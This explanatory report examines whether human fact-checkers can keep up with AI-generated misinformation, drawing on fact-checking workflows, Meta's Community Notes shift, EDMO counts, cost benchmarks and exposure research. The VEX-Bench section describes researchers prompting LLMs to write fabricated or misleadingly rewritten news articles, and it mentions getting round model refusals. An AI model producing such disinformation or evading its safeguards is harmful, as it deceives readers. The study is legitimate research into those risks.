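# Generative AI, misinformation and the limits of human fact-checking

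## What fact-checkers do and what generative AI changed

Fact-checking is a branch of journalism in which people compare statements that are already public with the evidence and publish what they find. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide in June 2026 for the Duke Reporters' Lab, a journalism research centre at Duke University. Fact-checking took its present form before generative AI (software that produces new text, images, sound or video on request), and much of the work is still reading documents, phoning people and arguing with colleagues.

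Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not the person spreading it knows that it is false. For instance, British politicians and journalists keep confusing the number of patients on National Health Service waiting lists with the number of cases, which is larger because one patient may be waiting for several treatments. Full Fact (2025), a British fact-checking organisation, reported seeing this mistake well over 50 times. Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone spreads in order to deceive. At GlobalFact 2026, the fact-checkers' annual conference, Lithuania's defence minister said that Russia had alleged that Ukraine sent the Russian drones that fell on Lithuanian territory, and that fake accounts based in Asia and Africa had amplified such stories (Jacobson, 2026).

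A claim is a statement of fact that evidence can support or refute. In May 2026 Donald Trump told reporters that gasoline prices had "come down very substantially today". Price records can show whether that is true, and a thousand posts repeating it would still contain one claim. A verdict is the conclusion of a fact-check. PolitiFact, the American site Jacobson writes for, rated the gasoline claim False. Two weeks before making that claim, Trump had said that the United States was producing more oil than Saudi Arabia and Russia combined, which PolitiFact rated Mostly True.

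### One check from first sighting to publication

Procter, Arana-Catania and colleagues interviewed eight people at Full Fact and a large British news organisation in late 2021 for *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023). One fact-checker described a piece from that week about a television host and another speaker who had told viewers that 90% of people in hospital with COVID were unvaccinated, when the real figure was about 36%.

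Before a claim can be checked, someone has to notice it. In Full Fact's *From deepfakes to conspiracy theories*, a staff journalist describes a weekly rota that gives each team member a source to watch, such as X or a database of public posts on Meta's platforms. Once a week the journalist starts at seven to read the front pages and listen to ministers' interviews. At a 9.45 meeting the editor commissions new checks.

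Before commissioning a fact-check, the team asks whether evidence could settle the matter. The French news agency AFP, which runs a large fact-checking operation, says in *How we work* that its teams verify facts, not opinions or beliefs, and publish nothing without strong, cross-checked evidence. Even a factual claim can be ambiguous. A well-known author wrote in a British weekly that vaccines can't stop the coronavirus spreading. This was true if she meant that some vaccinated people still catch it, but false if she meant that vaccination makes no difference to the spread. The fact-checker who told Procter and colleagues about the case concluded from the rest of the article that she meant the second.

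Fact-checkers then decide whether the claim is worth checking. An editor at the news organisation named three tests: how far the claim has spread, how severe the harm could be, and amplification, which includes the risk that a published check will spread the falsehood to people who hadn't seen it. The hospital figure scored high on spread because it had aired on national television and other people had repeated it. It scored low on harm because the speakers were using the wrong number to urge vaccination, which does reduce the risk of ending up in hospital, but the fact-checker still judged it worth correcting.

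To trace a claim's origin, a fact-checker searches backwards through a platform's timeline for the earliest post. Sometimes that post got almost no attention, and the claim reached its audience through a later copy by someone else. For a photograph or video, the work includes geolocation, which means using visible details to work out where it was taken.

The fact-checker found evidence for the hospital figure easily, having recently written about the subject, and knew at once that 90% was wrong. Unfamiliar topics take more work. Full Fact tends to start with documents and official statistics, and consults experts when a topic is technical or new to the team. The news organisation always seeks an expert, and preferably several, because it is anxious to protect its reputation for impartiality. To find a suitable expert, fact-checkers look into candidates' qualifications, past statements and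 financial interests. An editor recalled lobby groups whose names suggested support for climate policy but whose members were coal producers.

Fact-checkers also call or email the person who made the claim. *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking*, a 2022 study, describes organisations that do this near the end of the process, asking the speaker for a correction after judging the claim false. Because Full Fact runs an early shift, its journalists can contact a politician's office on the morning of the interview.

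Once the writer has a draft, a reviewer goes through the evidence again and "virtually does the same amount of work as the writer", according to one Full Fact fact-checker. The piece passes back and forth between them until both are satisfied, and then a subeditor checks it again from the start. Full Fact requires at least three people on every piece, and complex ones can involve eight or ten. At publication, the news organisation avoids live links to the false post and puts a word such as "false" across any picture of it, so that readers are not led back to the original.

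Many organisations also add ClaimReview, a standard set of tags, to the code of the finished page. The tags are invisible to the reader and have fixed fields for the claim, the person who made it and the verdict. They let a search engine or an app recognise the page as a fact-check and extract the verdict without having to interpret the prose. *2025 census* (Ryan, 2025) counted about 38,000 articles with these tags in the first five months of 2025, down from about 40,500 in the same months of 2024. A program can compare a new post with the past verdicts in these articles.

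Fact-checkers can work much faster when a claim has been checked before. Politicians repeat themselves, so for live events Full Fact prepares a document of old verdicts and can answer a familiar claim at once. During one election campaign that document grew to 22,785 words, according to Full Fact's *Multitasking, AI tools and 22,785 words of preparation*. New claims take longer. A Full Fact data scientist told Procter and colleagues that he had never tried to build software to choose which claims to check, because a fact-checker had described "hours of debate for every check". AFP's 126 fact-checking journalists published 6,855 checks in 2025, according to AFP's *What is fact-checking?*, or roughly one per journalist per week. A single check can take longer than that from commission to publication, since a Full Fact journalist may have five pieces in progress. The slowest case in the interviews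 was a piece on ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug that some people took against COVID. It took months because the team saw too little potential harm until people began rushing out to buy the drug.

Amateurs' checking times vary in the same way. In *Generating Fact Checking Briefs*, a 2020 study of volunteers, the times fell into two clusters. Volunteers took a short time on claims they could dismiss using common sense, such as a shark swimming on a Houston freeway, and a long time on claims that needed investigation.

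### Three routes to the reader

A correction can now reach a social media user in three ways. The oldest is the professional fact-check, which appears on the checker's own site and, on some platforms, as a label on the post with a link to the article.

A Community Note is a short text that a platform's users write beneath another user's post. Other users rate each proposed note, and the platform displays it only if enough people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. X, formerly Twitter, developed the system, and Meta has adopted a version of it.

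The third route is the chatbot fact-check, in which a user asks an AI assistant whether a claim or post is true. The user can ask privately or, on X, mention the platform's built-in assistant, Grok, in a public reply so that others see the answer too. The answer arrives within seconds, and no editor reads it first. Accuracy varies between assistants, as the Kosovan fact-checking group Hibrid.info found when it asked ChatGPT, the Chinese DeepSeek and the Russian Alice the same questions.

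### Meta's fact-checking programme

Fact-checking labels on posts exist largely because Meta paid for them. The company, then named Facebook, began working with outside fact-checkers in 2016, after a US presidential election in which false stories had circulated widely on its platform. At first, Facebook gave its partners lists of suspect articles and tagged an article "disputed" only after two organisations had marked it as false. Facebook said the tag typically cut the number of people who saw an article by 80%, but that the process usually took more than three days, according to Financial Advisor's *Facebook stumbles with early effort to stamp out fake news*. Fact-checkers complained that they could get through only a small fraction of their lists.

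In the programme's later form, a partner chose a post, researched it and rated it. Meta then labelled the post and, if the rating was "false", showed it to fewer people. Its software also looked for other posts making the same claim and labelled those without further human work. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) cites Meta's figure of 49.34 million labelled items in the European Union in 2025. Nearly all of these must be copies, because AFP, which describes its fact-checking network as the most extensive in the world, published fewer than 7,000 checks that year. *Comentarios a Consejo Asesor de Contenido de Meta sobre notas comunitarias* (2025), a submission by the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales, points out that fact-checkers neither removed posts nor punished accounts, and that Meta alone made those decisions.

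Many fact-checkers relied heavily on Meta's money. Nearly 160 fact-checking projects, about a third of the world's total, belonged to its programme in early 2025, by Ryan's count. The programme supplied on average 45.5% of revenue in 2024 and 34.3% in 2025 for organisations surveyed in the *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), which covers signatories to the International Fact-Checking Network's code of principles. TikTok also pays fact-checkers, on a much smaller scale.

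The fall followed an announcement on 7 January 2025, days before Trump's second inauguration. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would end the programme in the United States and introduce Community Notes, and presented the change as a return to free expression. Tests began that March, and three weeks later the first notes appeared in public and the American programme closed, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). Meta still removes misinformation that is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interference with political processes, according to its *Community Notes PAO* (2026). For other misinformation, American users now see a note at most. A note does not reduce a post's reach, and each copy of a post needs its own note and ratings.

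Meta says that it attaches notes to twice as many American posts a day as it once labelled, but the notes go to different posts. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025, compared with 20.5% for X. The comparison depends on one bureau's choice of topics, so it is a better guide to the overlap between amateurs and professionals than to the total amount of correction. The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first nationwide vote under the new arrangement. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, again found that amateurs behaved differently from professionals.

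Meta's fact-checking programme was still running outside the United States in late 2026, but the company had not committed to keeping it. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, a March 2026 opinion from the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, cites press reports that Meta had renewed its partners' contracts for the year at reduced funding. On 9 September, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, but not in Brazil. The public cannot see the notes during the test, and fact-checking continues. Meta wrote that it would look at "transitioning our third-party fact checking program" once it was confident in the product, but it has given no date. Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026) quotes that statement along with a spokesperson's assurance that there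 were no changes "at this time".

The Oversight Board objected within a day, arguing that notes cannot replace fact-checks partly because notes often rely on them, as The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reported. AFP and the International Fact-Checking Network also objected, though AFP and more than half of the organisations in the network's survey take part in the programme. In Europe, by contrast, the EU has pressed platforms to fact-check. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta and TikTok agree to fact-check border content after Ceuta tragedy*, reported that both companies gave way in August and agreed to fact-check misinformation about the border of Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast, after a surge there in July left nearly 100 people dead.

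### What generative AI made cheaper

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a vast body of text. During training, it predicts the next word or piece of a word in a passage, and its internal numbers are adjusted slightly after each error. Further training makes it answer questions and follow instructions. To write, the finished model computes a probability for every possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The pick usually involves chance, so the same request can produce many different wordings. No step in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. LLMs are still often right because their training text contains a lot of true information, and many assistants now search the web before they answer. But an LLM can write a false news story as fluently as a true one, unless its developers' safeguards stop it.

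Many image generators use a method called diffusion. Developers add random visual noise to captioned pictures and train a model to remove it. When a user gives the model a description, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step until a picture that fits the description remains. Video generators do something similar for many frames together, so that people and objects move consistently from one frame to the next.

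Generative AI lets people who spread falsehoods run a page without an author for every story. Mündges reports that European fact-checkers have repeatedly drawn attention to hundreds of pages that automatically post fabricated or misleading stories about politicians, celebrities and social issues. The operators also no longer need to know their readers' language or pay someone who does. One investigation Mündges links to, for example, concerns a Vietnamese clickbait operation behind AI hoaxes in Swedish.

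People used to have to reword each copy of a false claim themselves, which took almost as much work as writing the original. An LLM can turn one false claim into hundreds of posts with different phrasing, tone and supposed authors. This is a problem for systems like Meta's, where one fact-checker's verdict reaches millions of posts only if software can recognise that they make the same claim.

Fabricated visual evidence is the change that ordinary users can see most easily. Someone who wanted a picture of an event that never happened used to need editing skills, or had to put a false caption on a real photograph from another place or year. A checker can expose a false caption by finding the original photograph. A generated picture may have no original, so the checker has to argue from flaws in the image, the account that first posted it, or records of what was happening at the time and place.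 The fake also does not have to survive close study. At the 2026 conference that Jacobson covered, Adrianus Warmenhoven, a cybersecurity adviser at the software company NordVPN, said that a person who wants to spread misinformation only has to aim for "good enough".

It is less certain how much of fact-checkers' work now involves AI-generated material. In *AI-Generated Misinformation*, Cazzamatta and Sarısakaloğlu (2025) analysed 136 fact-checking articles from Brazil, Germany and the United Kingdom and interviewed 13 experts. They concluded that checkers had still verified only a limited amount of AI-generated misinformation. The articles they analysed date from 2023 and 2024, before the current generators. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey of February 2026, 49.6% of organisations called deepfakes and other synthetic media a major challenge to their work, and another 42.3%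 called them a moderate one. The survey asked about difficulty, which can rise faster than the number of fakes if each one takes longer to disprove.

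## The view that false claims exceed what human checkers can handle

Many fact-checkers and their supporters hold that no realistic number of journalists could keep up with the false claims now circulating. Claims arrive faster than people can research them, and inventing one takes far less work than disproving it. Generative AI widens both gaps because it makes false claims even easier to invent and lets one person publish as much as a newsroom. Full Fact (2026) wrote that corrections rarely match the "volume, velocity and complexity" of what circulates, most visibly in elections and emergencies, when people want answers before reliable information exists. The EESC, an advisory body of the European Union, similarly wrote that "lies travel faster than facts" when introducing an interview about fact-checking.

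If they are right, most false claims will go unanswered however hard fact-checkers work, unless someone finds a much faster way to check them.

### Fewer organisations, most of them small

Fact-checking grew quickly for years and has now begun to shrink. The number of active projects rose from about 180 at the end of 2016 to a peak of 464 in 2024, then fell to 441 at the end of 2025 and 437 by June 2026. Ryan counted 10 projects that opened in 2025 and more than 30 that stopped publishing. Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas each lost a handful. The Washington Post dropped its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years when its author, Glenn Kessler, took a buyout, and the Ireland-based Logically Facts closed after losing its income from Meta and TikTok. The overall fall is still small, at about 4% in a year.

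Ryan's count gives every project equal weight, so staff numbers are a better guide to how much checking people can do. In the International Fact-Checking Network's February 2026 survey, 61.7% of organisations had ten or fewer full-time employees, and more than a third had five or fewer. If every organisation had the minimum number of staff in its size band, the 141 respondents would employ about 1,400 full-time staff, nearly half of them at the 22 largest organisations. The true total must be higher, but not all staff check claims.

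More organisations are now losing staff than gaining them. In 2025, 38.3% cut full-time staff and 23.4% added some. A year earlier, 42.6% had added staff and 14.9% had cut them. The direct question about cuts is safer evidence than the size of the typical respondent, which has grown since the previous survey, when organisations with ten or fewer employees made up 73.7% of respondents. That growth may have occurred because a different set of organisations answered, or because some of the smallest closed or left the network.

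### How much of the work involves AI

Full Fact suspected AI in four of the fact-checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025. By October 2026, according to Full Fact's *What’s the harm?* (2026), AI-generated false content made up nearly a quarter of what it checked.

Two years earlier the worry had looked premature. During the 2024 British general election, Full Fact's editor, Steve Nowottny, said that AI content had so far caused fewer problems than expected, the trade magazine Press Gazette reported. *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a study led by Google researchers, found that AI-generated images had become common in fact-checks only in 2023. Simpler methods, such as putting a false caption on a real picture, still made up the majority when the data ended that November.

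The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of fact-checkers and researchers, publishes a monthly count based on a questionnaire to its member organisations. Those in the EU and Norway that reply report how many fact-checks they published and how many dealt with content created or altered with AI. In EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026), 35 organisations reported 1,525 checks for September 2026, of which 235 involved AI. The table compares that month with four earlier ones.

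| Month | Checks published | Checks involving AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% |
| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% |
| February 2026 | 1,253 | 211 | 17% |
| June 2026 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% |
| September 2026 | 1,525 | 235 | 15% |

October's share was a record at the time (EDMO, 2026), and December's set another (EDMO, 2026). The share rose further in January, to about 20%, a figure inferred from the fall of three percentage points that EDMO (2026) reported in February. It dropped to about 11% in May and recovered in June. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) attributed the increase to a fashion for AI-generated videos of football fans, many of them sexualised. One of the most popular showed a fan dressed as Adolf Hitler at a Germany match.

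These percentages make the growth look steadier than it was. In both October 2025 and June 2026, 32 organisations published 210 checks involving AI, according to EDMO (2025) and the June report. The share rose from 12% to 15% only because the organisations published 361 fewer checks in total. In all five months, the number involving AI stayed between 210 and 252. AI fakes may have levelled off, or checkers may have reached the limit of what they can handle, in which case they would publish about as many checks even if the number of fakes doubled.

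For the same reason, nobody can infer the share of AI content in circulation from its share in published checks. Fact-checkers choose their subjects, and a striking fake picture is an appealing one because it is clearly false, readers are curious about it, and it provides an obvious illustration for the article. Suppose that 5% of false claims involved AI and that checkers were four times as likely to pick one of those as any other. AI would then account for about 17% of their checks, close to EDMO's figure. Full Fact acknowledges that its cases are ones that checkers chose to write about and do not necessarily reflect how common AI content is.

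Published checks can also understate the role of AI. A checker who disproves a written claim usually can't tell whether a person or an LLM wrote it, so most of the AI content in these counts is probably pictures, video and sound. Each check counts once, however many people saw the fake. A high count also doesn't mean the danger is high. In Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, 66 of 112 examples had little or no potential for the kinds of harm the researchers were looking for.

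Most of the material that fact-checkers examine still involves no AI. Full Fact says that it more often sees real information used misleadingly than outright fabrication. Before the English local elections of May 2026, for instance, it found more than 50 campaign leaflets with a chart or graphic. At least 14 of these gave no reliable evidence for their claims about the local contest, or misled in some other way. Some used national polls to show who could win a particular ward. Anyone with a spreadsheet could have made any of these charts 20 years ago, but a checker still has to find the right local figures to correct them.

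### Checks per day against doubtful posts per day

Estimating how much fact-checkers miss requires a count of doubtful claims that doesn't depend on what they chose to check. X comes close to providing one through the several feeds of possibly misleading posts it gives to programs that draft Community Notes. The broadest feed contains roughly 24,000 posts a day.

Factnameh, the only Persian-language member of the International Fact-Checking Network, shows how much an outlet can publish under pressure. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire took effect on 8 April. In those 40 days Factnameh published 92 fact-checks and investigative reports, or about 2.3 a day, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI*. If all 437 fact-checking projects in the world kept up that pace, they would publish about 1,000 checks a day (437 × 2.3 ≈ 1,005), or one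 for every 24 posts in X's feed.

A thousand fact-checks a day worldwide is a generous estimate. The organisations in EDMO's September count averaged about 1.5 a day each, and if every project in the world matched that rate, the total would be around 630. Full Fact published just over two pieces a day in 2025, including some that were not fact-checks. The tagged articles in Ryan's 2025 census come to about 250 a day worldwide, although not every organisation uses the tags.

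Even so, the ratio of 24 to 1 says less than it seems to, because the feed counts posts and fact-checkers count claims. Many of the flagged posts are accurate, and many others repeat the same claim. If *a* is the share of posts that are accurate and *k* is the average number of posts making each claim, the number of separate false claims per day is

24,000 × (1 − *a*) ÷ *k*.

If half the posts are accurate and each false claim appears in 12 posts, the feed contains 1,000 false claims a day, which the world's fact-checkers could barely cover at Factnameh's wartime pace. If each false claim appears in only three posts, the feed contains 4,000. An LLM that rewords one claim raises *k*, the number of posts per claim, but this adds no research as long as checkers recognise the copies. An LLM that invents a new story for every post keeps *k* close to one.

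Accurate posts can also take up a checker's time. On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed 160 children and five members of staff. Genuine videos of the aftermath spread widely, and so did posts claiming the footage came from earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh had to trace the videos to the school before anyone could say with confidence that they were real.

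The shortage is worse than the ratio suggests, for several reasons. Fact-checkers can't give all their time to X. In the network's survey, 78.1% of organisations named Meta's platforms among the most common sources of the false content they handled, compared with 59.9% for X and 59.1% for TikTok, and most organisations also check politicians. Two organisations often check the same claim, so 1,000 checks cover fewer than 1,000 claims. EDMO reported a false story in Germany in June that Angela Merkel had admitted letting in migrants to curb the far right, and found a version in Hungary in September. A German check would save a Hungarian journalist most of the research, but Hungarian readers would still need an article in their own language. Spare capacity in one country is also little help in another. If Factnameh is overwhelmed, for example, a team in Brazil can't check its Persian videos.

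Full Fact's figures for the 2024 election need similar care. Its software analysed 142,909 articles, transcripts and social media posts during the campaign, and its staff produced about 217 verdicts, or one for roughly every 660 items. Many of those items presumably contained nothing that anyone would want to check, so the ratio probably exaggerates the shortfall in fact-checking.

Fact-checkers almost certainly can't examine every doubtful post, even on a single platform. The number of separate false claims they miss is much less certain, and it depends more on how often posts repeat one another than on how many posts there are.

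### Why checkers have to select

A backlog grows whenever claims arrive faster than a team can check them, even if the difference is small. If *λ* claims worth checking arrive each day and the team can check *μ*, the backlog after *t* days is (*λ* − *μ*) × *t*. An outlet that can check 2.3 claims a day and receives three worth checking falls behind by 0.7 a day. After 40 days it has 28 unchecked claims, or about 12 days' work. If arrivals then drop to two a day, the team can reduce the backlog by only 0.3 claims a day, and clearing it takes about three months.

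Delays build up even when a team has enough capacity on average, because claims arrive irregularly and some take much longer than others. In the simplest queueing model, which treats arrival and completion times as random, the average number of claims waiting or in progress is *ρ* ÷ (1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is arrivals divided by capacity. A team that is busy 80% of the time has an average of four claims on hand, while one that is busy 95% of the time has 19. A small team that loses a member or two can therefore slow down much more than the size of the cut suggests.

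Real claims come in bursts, which strain a team more than this model implies. ASL19 counted how often Grok named Factnameh in its replies on X, which gives a rough idea of how many people were asking about Iranian footage. The count rose from three on the day before the war to 147 on the first day and 214 on the second. In Europe, immigration's share of the checks counted by EDMO fell eight percentage points from August, when the crisis at Ceuta was at its height, to 14% in September. An organisation that hired enough people for August would have had too many in September, and few have the money to hire that many.

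Fact-checking teams could in theory work through the backlog after a burst of false claims, but many of the checks would be useless by then. During a parliamentary by-election in the Welsh town of Caerphilly in October 2025, false claims about the result circulated in a format that suggested they came from Google. They spread while people were still voting, so a correction a week later could not have helped voters.

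Fact-checkers therefore drop most of what they see. When claims arrive much faster than a team can check them, the share left unchecked matters more than the length of the queue. A team that can handle two claims out of 30 will leave 93% unchecked, and doubling its staff would still leave 87%. Some organisations may already be narrowing what they cover. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of organisations in the network's survey that covered climate science fell from 75.2% to 55.5%, and the shares for every other topic listed fell too. The network could not say whether teams had less time or had chosen to focus on fewer subjects.

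Choosing which claims to check takes time, because someone has to look at each one to rank it. People who spread falsehoods can also exploit the ranking to waste checkers' effort. A false story that looks important and well sourced will go to the front of the queue and may take days to disprove.

### The cost of making and checking a claim

*VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the cost of writing a false article with the cost of checking it. The researchers asked seven LLMs, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (both since replaced by newer models), to write misleading articles on 60 topics in areas such as health, politics and finance. Each model had two tasks per topic, one to invent a story and the other to rewrite a true article so that it misled. The researchers prompted each model in seven ways, for a total of 5,880 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as an agent with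 web search, then checked the articles.

Writing an article cost 1.45 US cents on average, and checking it cost 17.86 cents, or 12.4 times as much. About two-thirds of the checking cost went on web searches, which the researchers priced at 2.5 cents each, so the checking agent made four or five searches for a typical article. The ratio depended mainly on the price of the writing model, because checking cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model wrote the article. An article by Gemini 3.1 Pro cost 4.34 cents to write and 3.6 times as much to check, while one by Grok 4.1 Fast cost 0.13 cents to write and 169 times as much to check. The ratio can therefore keep growing as writing models get cheaper, even if falsehoods become no harder to disprove. Cheaper models would also reduce the agent's reading and reasoning costs, but not its search fees.

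The averages cover only attempts that produced a usable article. When the researchers simply asked for an invented story, the models refused about two-thirds of the time, so someone with no skill at getting round safeguards would pay a few cents more per article at these prices.

The gap is far larger when a person does the checking. AFP publishes roughly one check per journalist per week. If a week of a journalist's work costs $1,000, an illustrative figure, one published check costs as much as 69,000 of the generated articles. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because a published check includes interviews, editing and a readable explanation, none of which the agent produced. But it is closer than the 12 to 1 ratio to the choice a fact-checking organisation faces.

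Huang and colleagues also used an LLM judge to estimate how hard the articles would look to someone deciding what to check. It rated each article from 1 to 5 on five qualities: how many checkable claims it made, how much harm it could do, how authoritative its sources seemed, how closely it resembled real journalism, and how much effort it would take to verify. An effort score of 1 meant that someone could debunk the article within a minute, while a 5 meant that several claims needed an expert and some might be impossible to verify. The researchers adjusted the judge's instructions until its ratings broadly agreed with those of two people who had scored 100 of the articles.

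Neither the judge nor the two people looked anything up, so the ratings describe apparent difficulty. They do seem to track actual difficulty to some extent, since the checking agent more often found too little evidence to decide whether a claim was true when the judge's effort score was higher.

Invented stories generally scored higher on effort than rewritten ones. They tended to combine real institutions, such as the US Federal Reserve, with made-up experts and press contacts. A checker can confirm within seconds that the Federal Reserve is real, but may need a reply from its press office to show that it never employed a particular economist or produced a particular internal estimate. Full Fact faced the same difficulty in 2025 with a fabricated article that carried the name of Yvette Cooper, then Britain's Home Secretary, and imitated the Guardian's style. Disproving such an attribution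 can depend on official confirmation, which may be slow.

The rewritten articles looked more credible than the invented ones because they kept the original's real sources and many of its true statements. Depending on the prompting method, the agent found support for 25% to 83% of their claims. A checker going through one of the better rewrites claim by claim would find most of it correct, and might have to compare it with the original article to see what the model had changed.

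These results support the fact-checkers' view that a falsehood costs more to check than to make, but that cost ratio doesn't by itself mean more work for checkers. An article that nobody reads needs no correction, and VEX-Bench leaves out the cost of winning an audience. The ratio is also based on one check per article, although a single check can answer thousands of copies.

At 17.86 cents a post, an AI agent could check all 24,000 posts in X's widest feed for about $4,300 a day. A large platform could easily afford that, so money would no longer be the main constraint. But the agent in VEX-Bench could consult only public web pages, and the articles that looked hardest to verify were the most likely to need steps it could not take, such as phoning an expert or asking an institution for unpublished records.

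## The view that the volume of false content matters less than its audience

Some researchers think that checking all 24,000 posts a day would mostly waste effort, because a false post that nobody reads does no harm. People have limited attention and spend most of it on entertainment, friends and a few familiar news sources. A small group of people who look for false content make up most of its audience, and they already find plenty. A million more false posts would compete for the same hours of reading, and most would get no readers. If so, the number of unchecked claims is a poor measure of harm.

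### Why more supply might change little

Within a year of ChatGPT's release, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that the volume of false content matters less than its audience. Their premise is that more false content increases the spread of misinformation only if such content was scarce, or if people wanted more of it than they could find.

They argue that neither was true. Misinformation was already cheap to produce, and a great deal of it went unnoticed. Anyone who wanted a false story about vaccines or an election could find one, usually for free. Such readers are also easy to satisfy because they care more about the broad narrative than about any particular story. Someone convinced that an election was rigged may accept a miscaptioned photograph of discarded ballots as readily as an AI-generated video. Everyone has the same access to misinformation,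 but its heavy consumers stand out for their low trust in institutions or strong partisanship. The last premise is that people have limited time to read posts, however many AI produces.

The three researchers also doubted that better-made fakes would matter much, because photo-editing software had long allowed convincing forgeries and most people would rarely see the improved versions. AI could also help reliable journalism. They estimated that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content to tip the balance. Those figures are consistent with misinformation making up 1% to 5% of what people consume, since reliable content would then outweigh it by between 19 to 1 and 99 to 1. But misinformation could grow substantially without tipping the balance. If it started at 5% and its appeal doubled, its share would rise to about 9.5%, and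 people would see nearly twice as much of it.

The third fear they disputed was that AI would tailor falsehoods to each reader. They argued that AI doesn't improve the systems that deliver targeted messages, and that LLMs had too little information about individual users. The second point is out of date, since some assistants now keep information about their users from one conversation to the next, but an outsider running a disinformation campaign can't normally see it.

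Simon and Altay returned to the subject after the 2024 elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025). They argue that even if people used AI only to produce misinformation, it would still have to reach voters, which they call the main bottleneck, and then persuade them. They accept that AI content could have more effect on subjects about which little other information is available, and that conversations with LLMs can change people's minds, for example about conspiracy theories or vaccines. But the people in the experiments that showed this were paid volunteers, and a campaign would need some other way to get voters to sit through the conversation.

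### Who sees false content

The argument depends on measurements of what people see. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) reviews these measurements and concludes that exposure is low on average and concentrated in a small minority.

Proponents of this view argue that a large view count means little without the total number of views. In the first quarter of 2023, the 20 most-viewed Facebook posts in the United States together had 776.3 million views. That was 0.04% of all views on the platform there, which implies a total of nearly two trillion. The press widely repeated Facebook's report that posts by Russian trolls had reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, but those posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds.

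Untrustworthy websites had a larger but still small share of news reading. They received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election. Between 2017 and 2021, they accounted for 0.1% to 4.4% of web traffic on average across the United States, Britain, France and Germany.

Even these averages overstate what a typical person sees. During and just after the 2016 campaign, 1% of Twitter users received 80% of the exposures to links from dubious websites. If 100 users averaged ten exposures, one would have 800 and the other 99 would have about two each. Similarly, less than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of vaccine-sceptical content between 2016 and 2019.

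Most of these studies judge whole websites, so they count true stories on bad sites as misinformation and miss false stories on good ones. They also tend to miss what people see inside mobile apps. They would not count an AI-generated video that someone uploads directly to TikTok, because no untrustworthy website is involved. The figures also predate the wide use of AI image and video generators, so they describe the audience that AI fakes had to compete for but can't show how well those fakes have done since.

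Low average exposure to false content can also hide serious harm. Budak and colleagues think the risk is greatest among the few people who see the most false and extreme content, and want platforms held accountable for their part in supplying it.

### Checking the most-viewed 1%

If a few posts get most of the views, fact-checkers can cover much of the exposure without covering many posts. Suppose that views of the 24,000 posts in X's widest feed are inversely proportional to rank, so the second most-viewed post gets half as many views as the first, the third gets a third as many, and so on. The top *n* posts then receive this share of all views:

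(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/24,000).

The top 1%, or 240 posts, would receive 57% of views (6.06 ÷ 10.66). Some of those posts would be accurate and need no correction. At Factnameh's wartime pace, the world's fact-checkers might manage 1,000 checks a day, which would cover 70% of views even if each check dealt with only one post.

The result depends on how steeply views fall with rank. If views are inversely proportional to rank to the power of 1.2, the top 1% of posts gets 80% of views. If they are inversely proportional to the square root of rank, the top 1% gets about 10%, and checking the most popular posts would miss most of the exposure. The figures for Twitter users don't show which case is closer to reality, because they describe how exposure is spread across people rather than across posts. A small group could receive most of the exposure through thousands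 of different posts, each with few views.

Fact-checkers also can't know in advance which posts will be in the top 1%. If they identified all 240 but published each check after the post had received half its views, they could reach at most about 28% of the exposure in the first example.

### The 78 election deepfakes

The 2024 elections were an early test of the claim that AI adds little to existing methods. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case of AI use that WIRED magazine had collected from that year's elections worldwide. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they judged whether each use was meant to deceive and, if so, what similar content would have cost without AI.

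Kapoor and Narayanan found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. Most of these were ordinary campaigning, parody, or wrong answers from chatbots. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned version of it to talk to voters. The other 39 cases were deceptive, and four of those were financial scams. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that, in every deceptive case, hired editors or actors could have made something similar for a few hundred dollars at most.

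Cheap fakes, which use simple methods such as slowing down a video or cutting a word from a speech, were also far more common than AI-generated content. The News Literacy Project, an American education group, found them seven times as often in misinformation about the US election. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* quoted the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who said AI had not driven two of the main falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, one about immigrants eating people's pets and the other about the government's response to two hurricanes.

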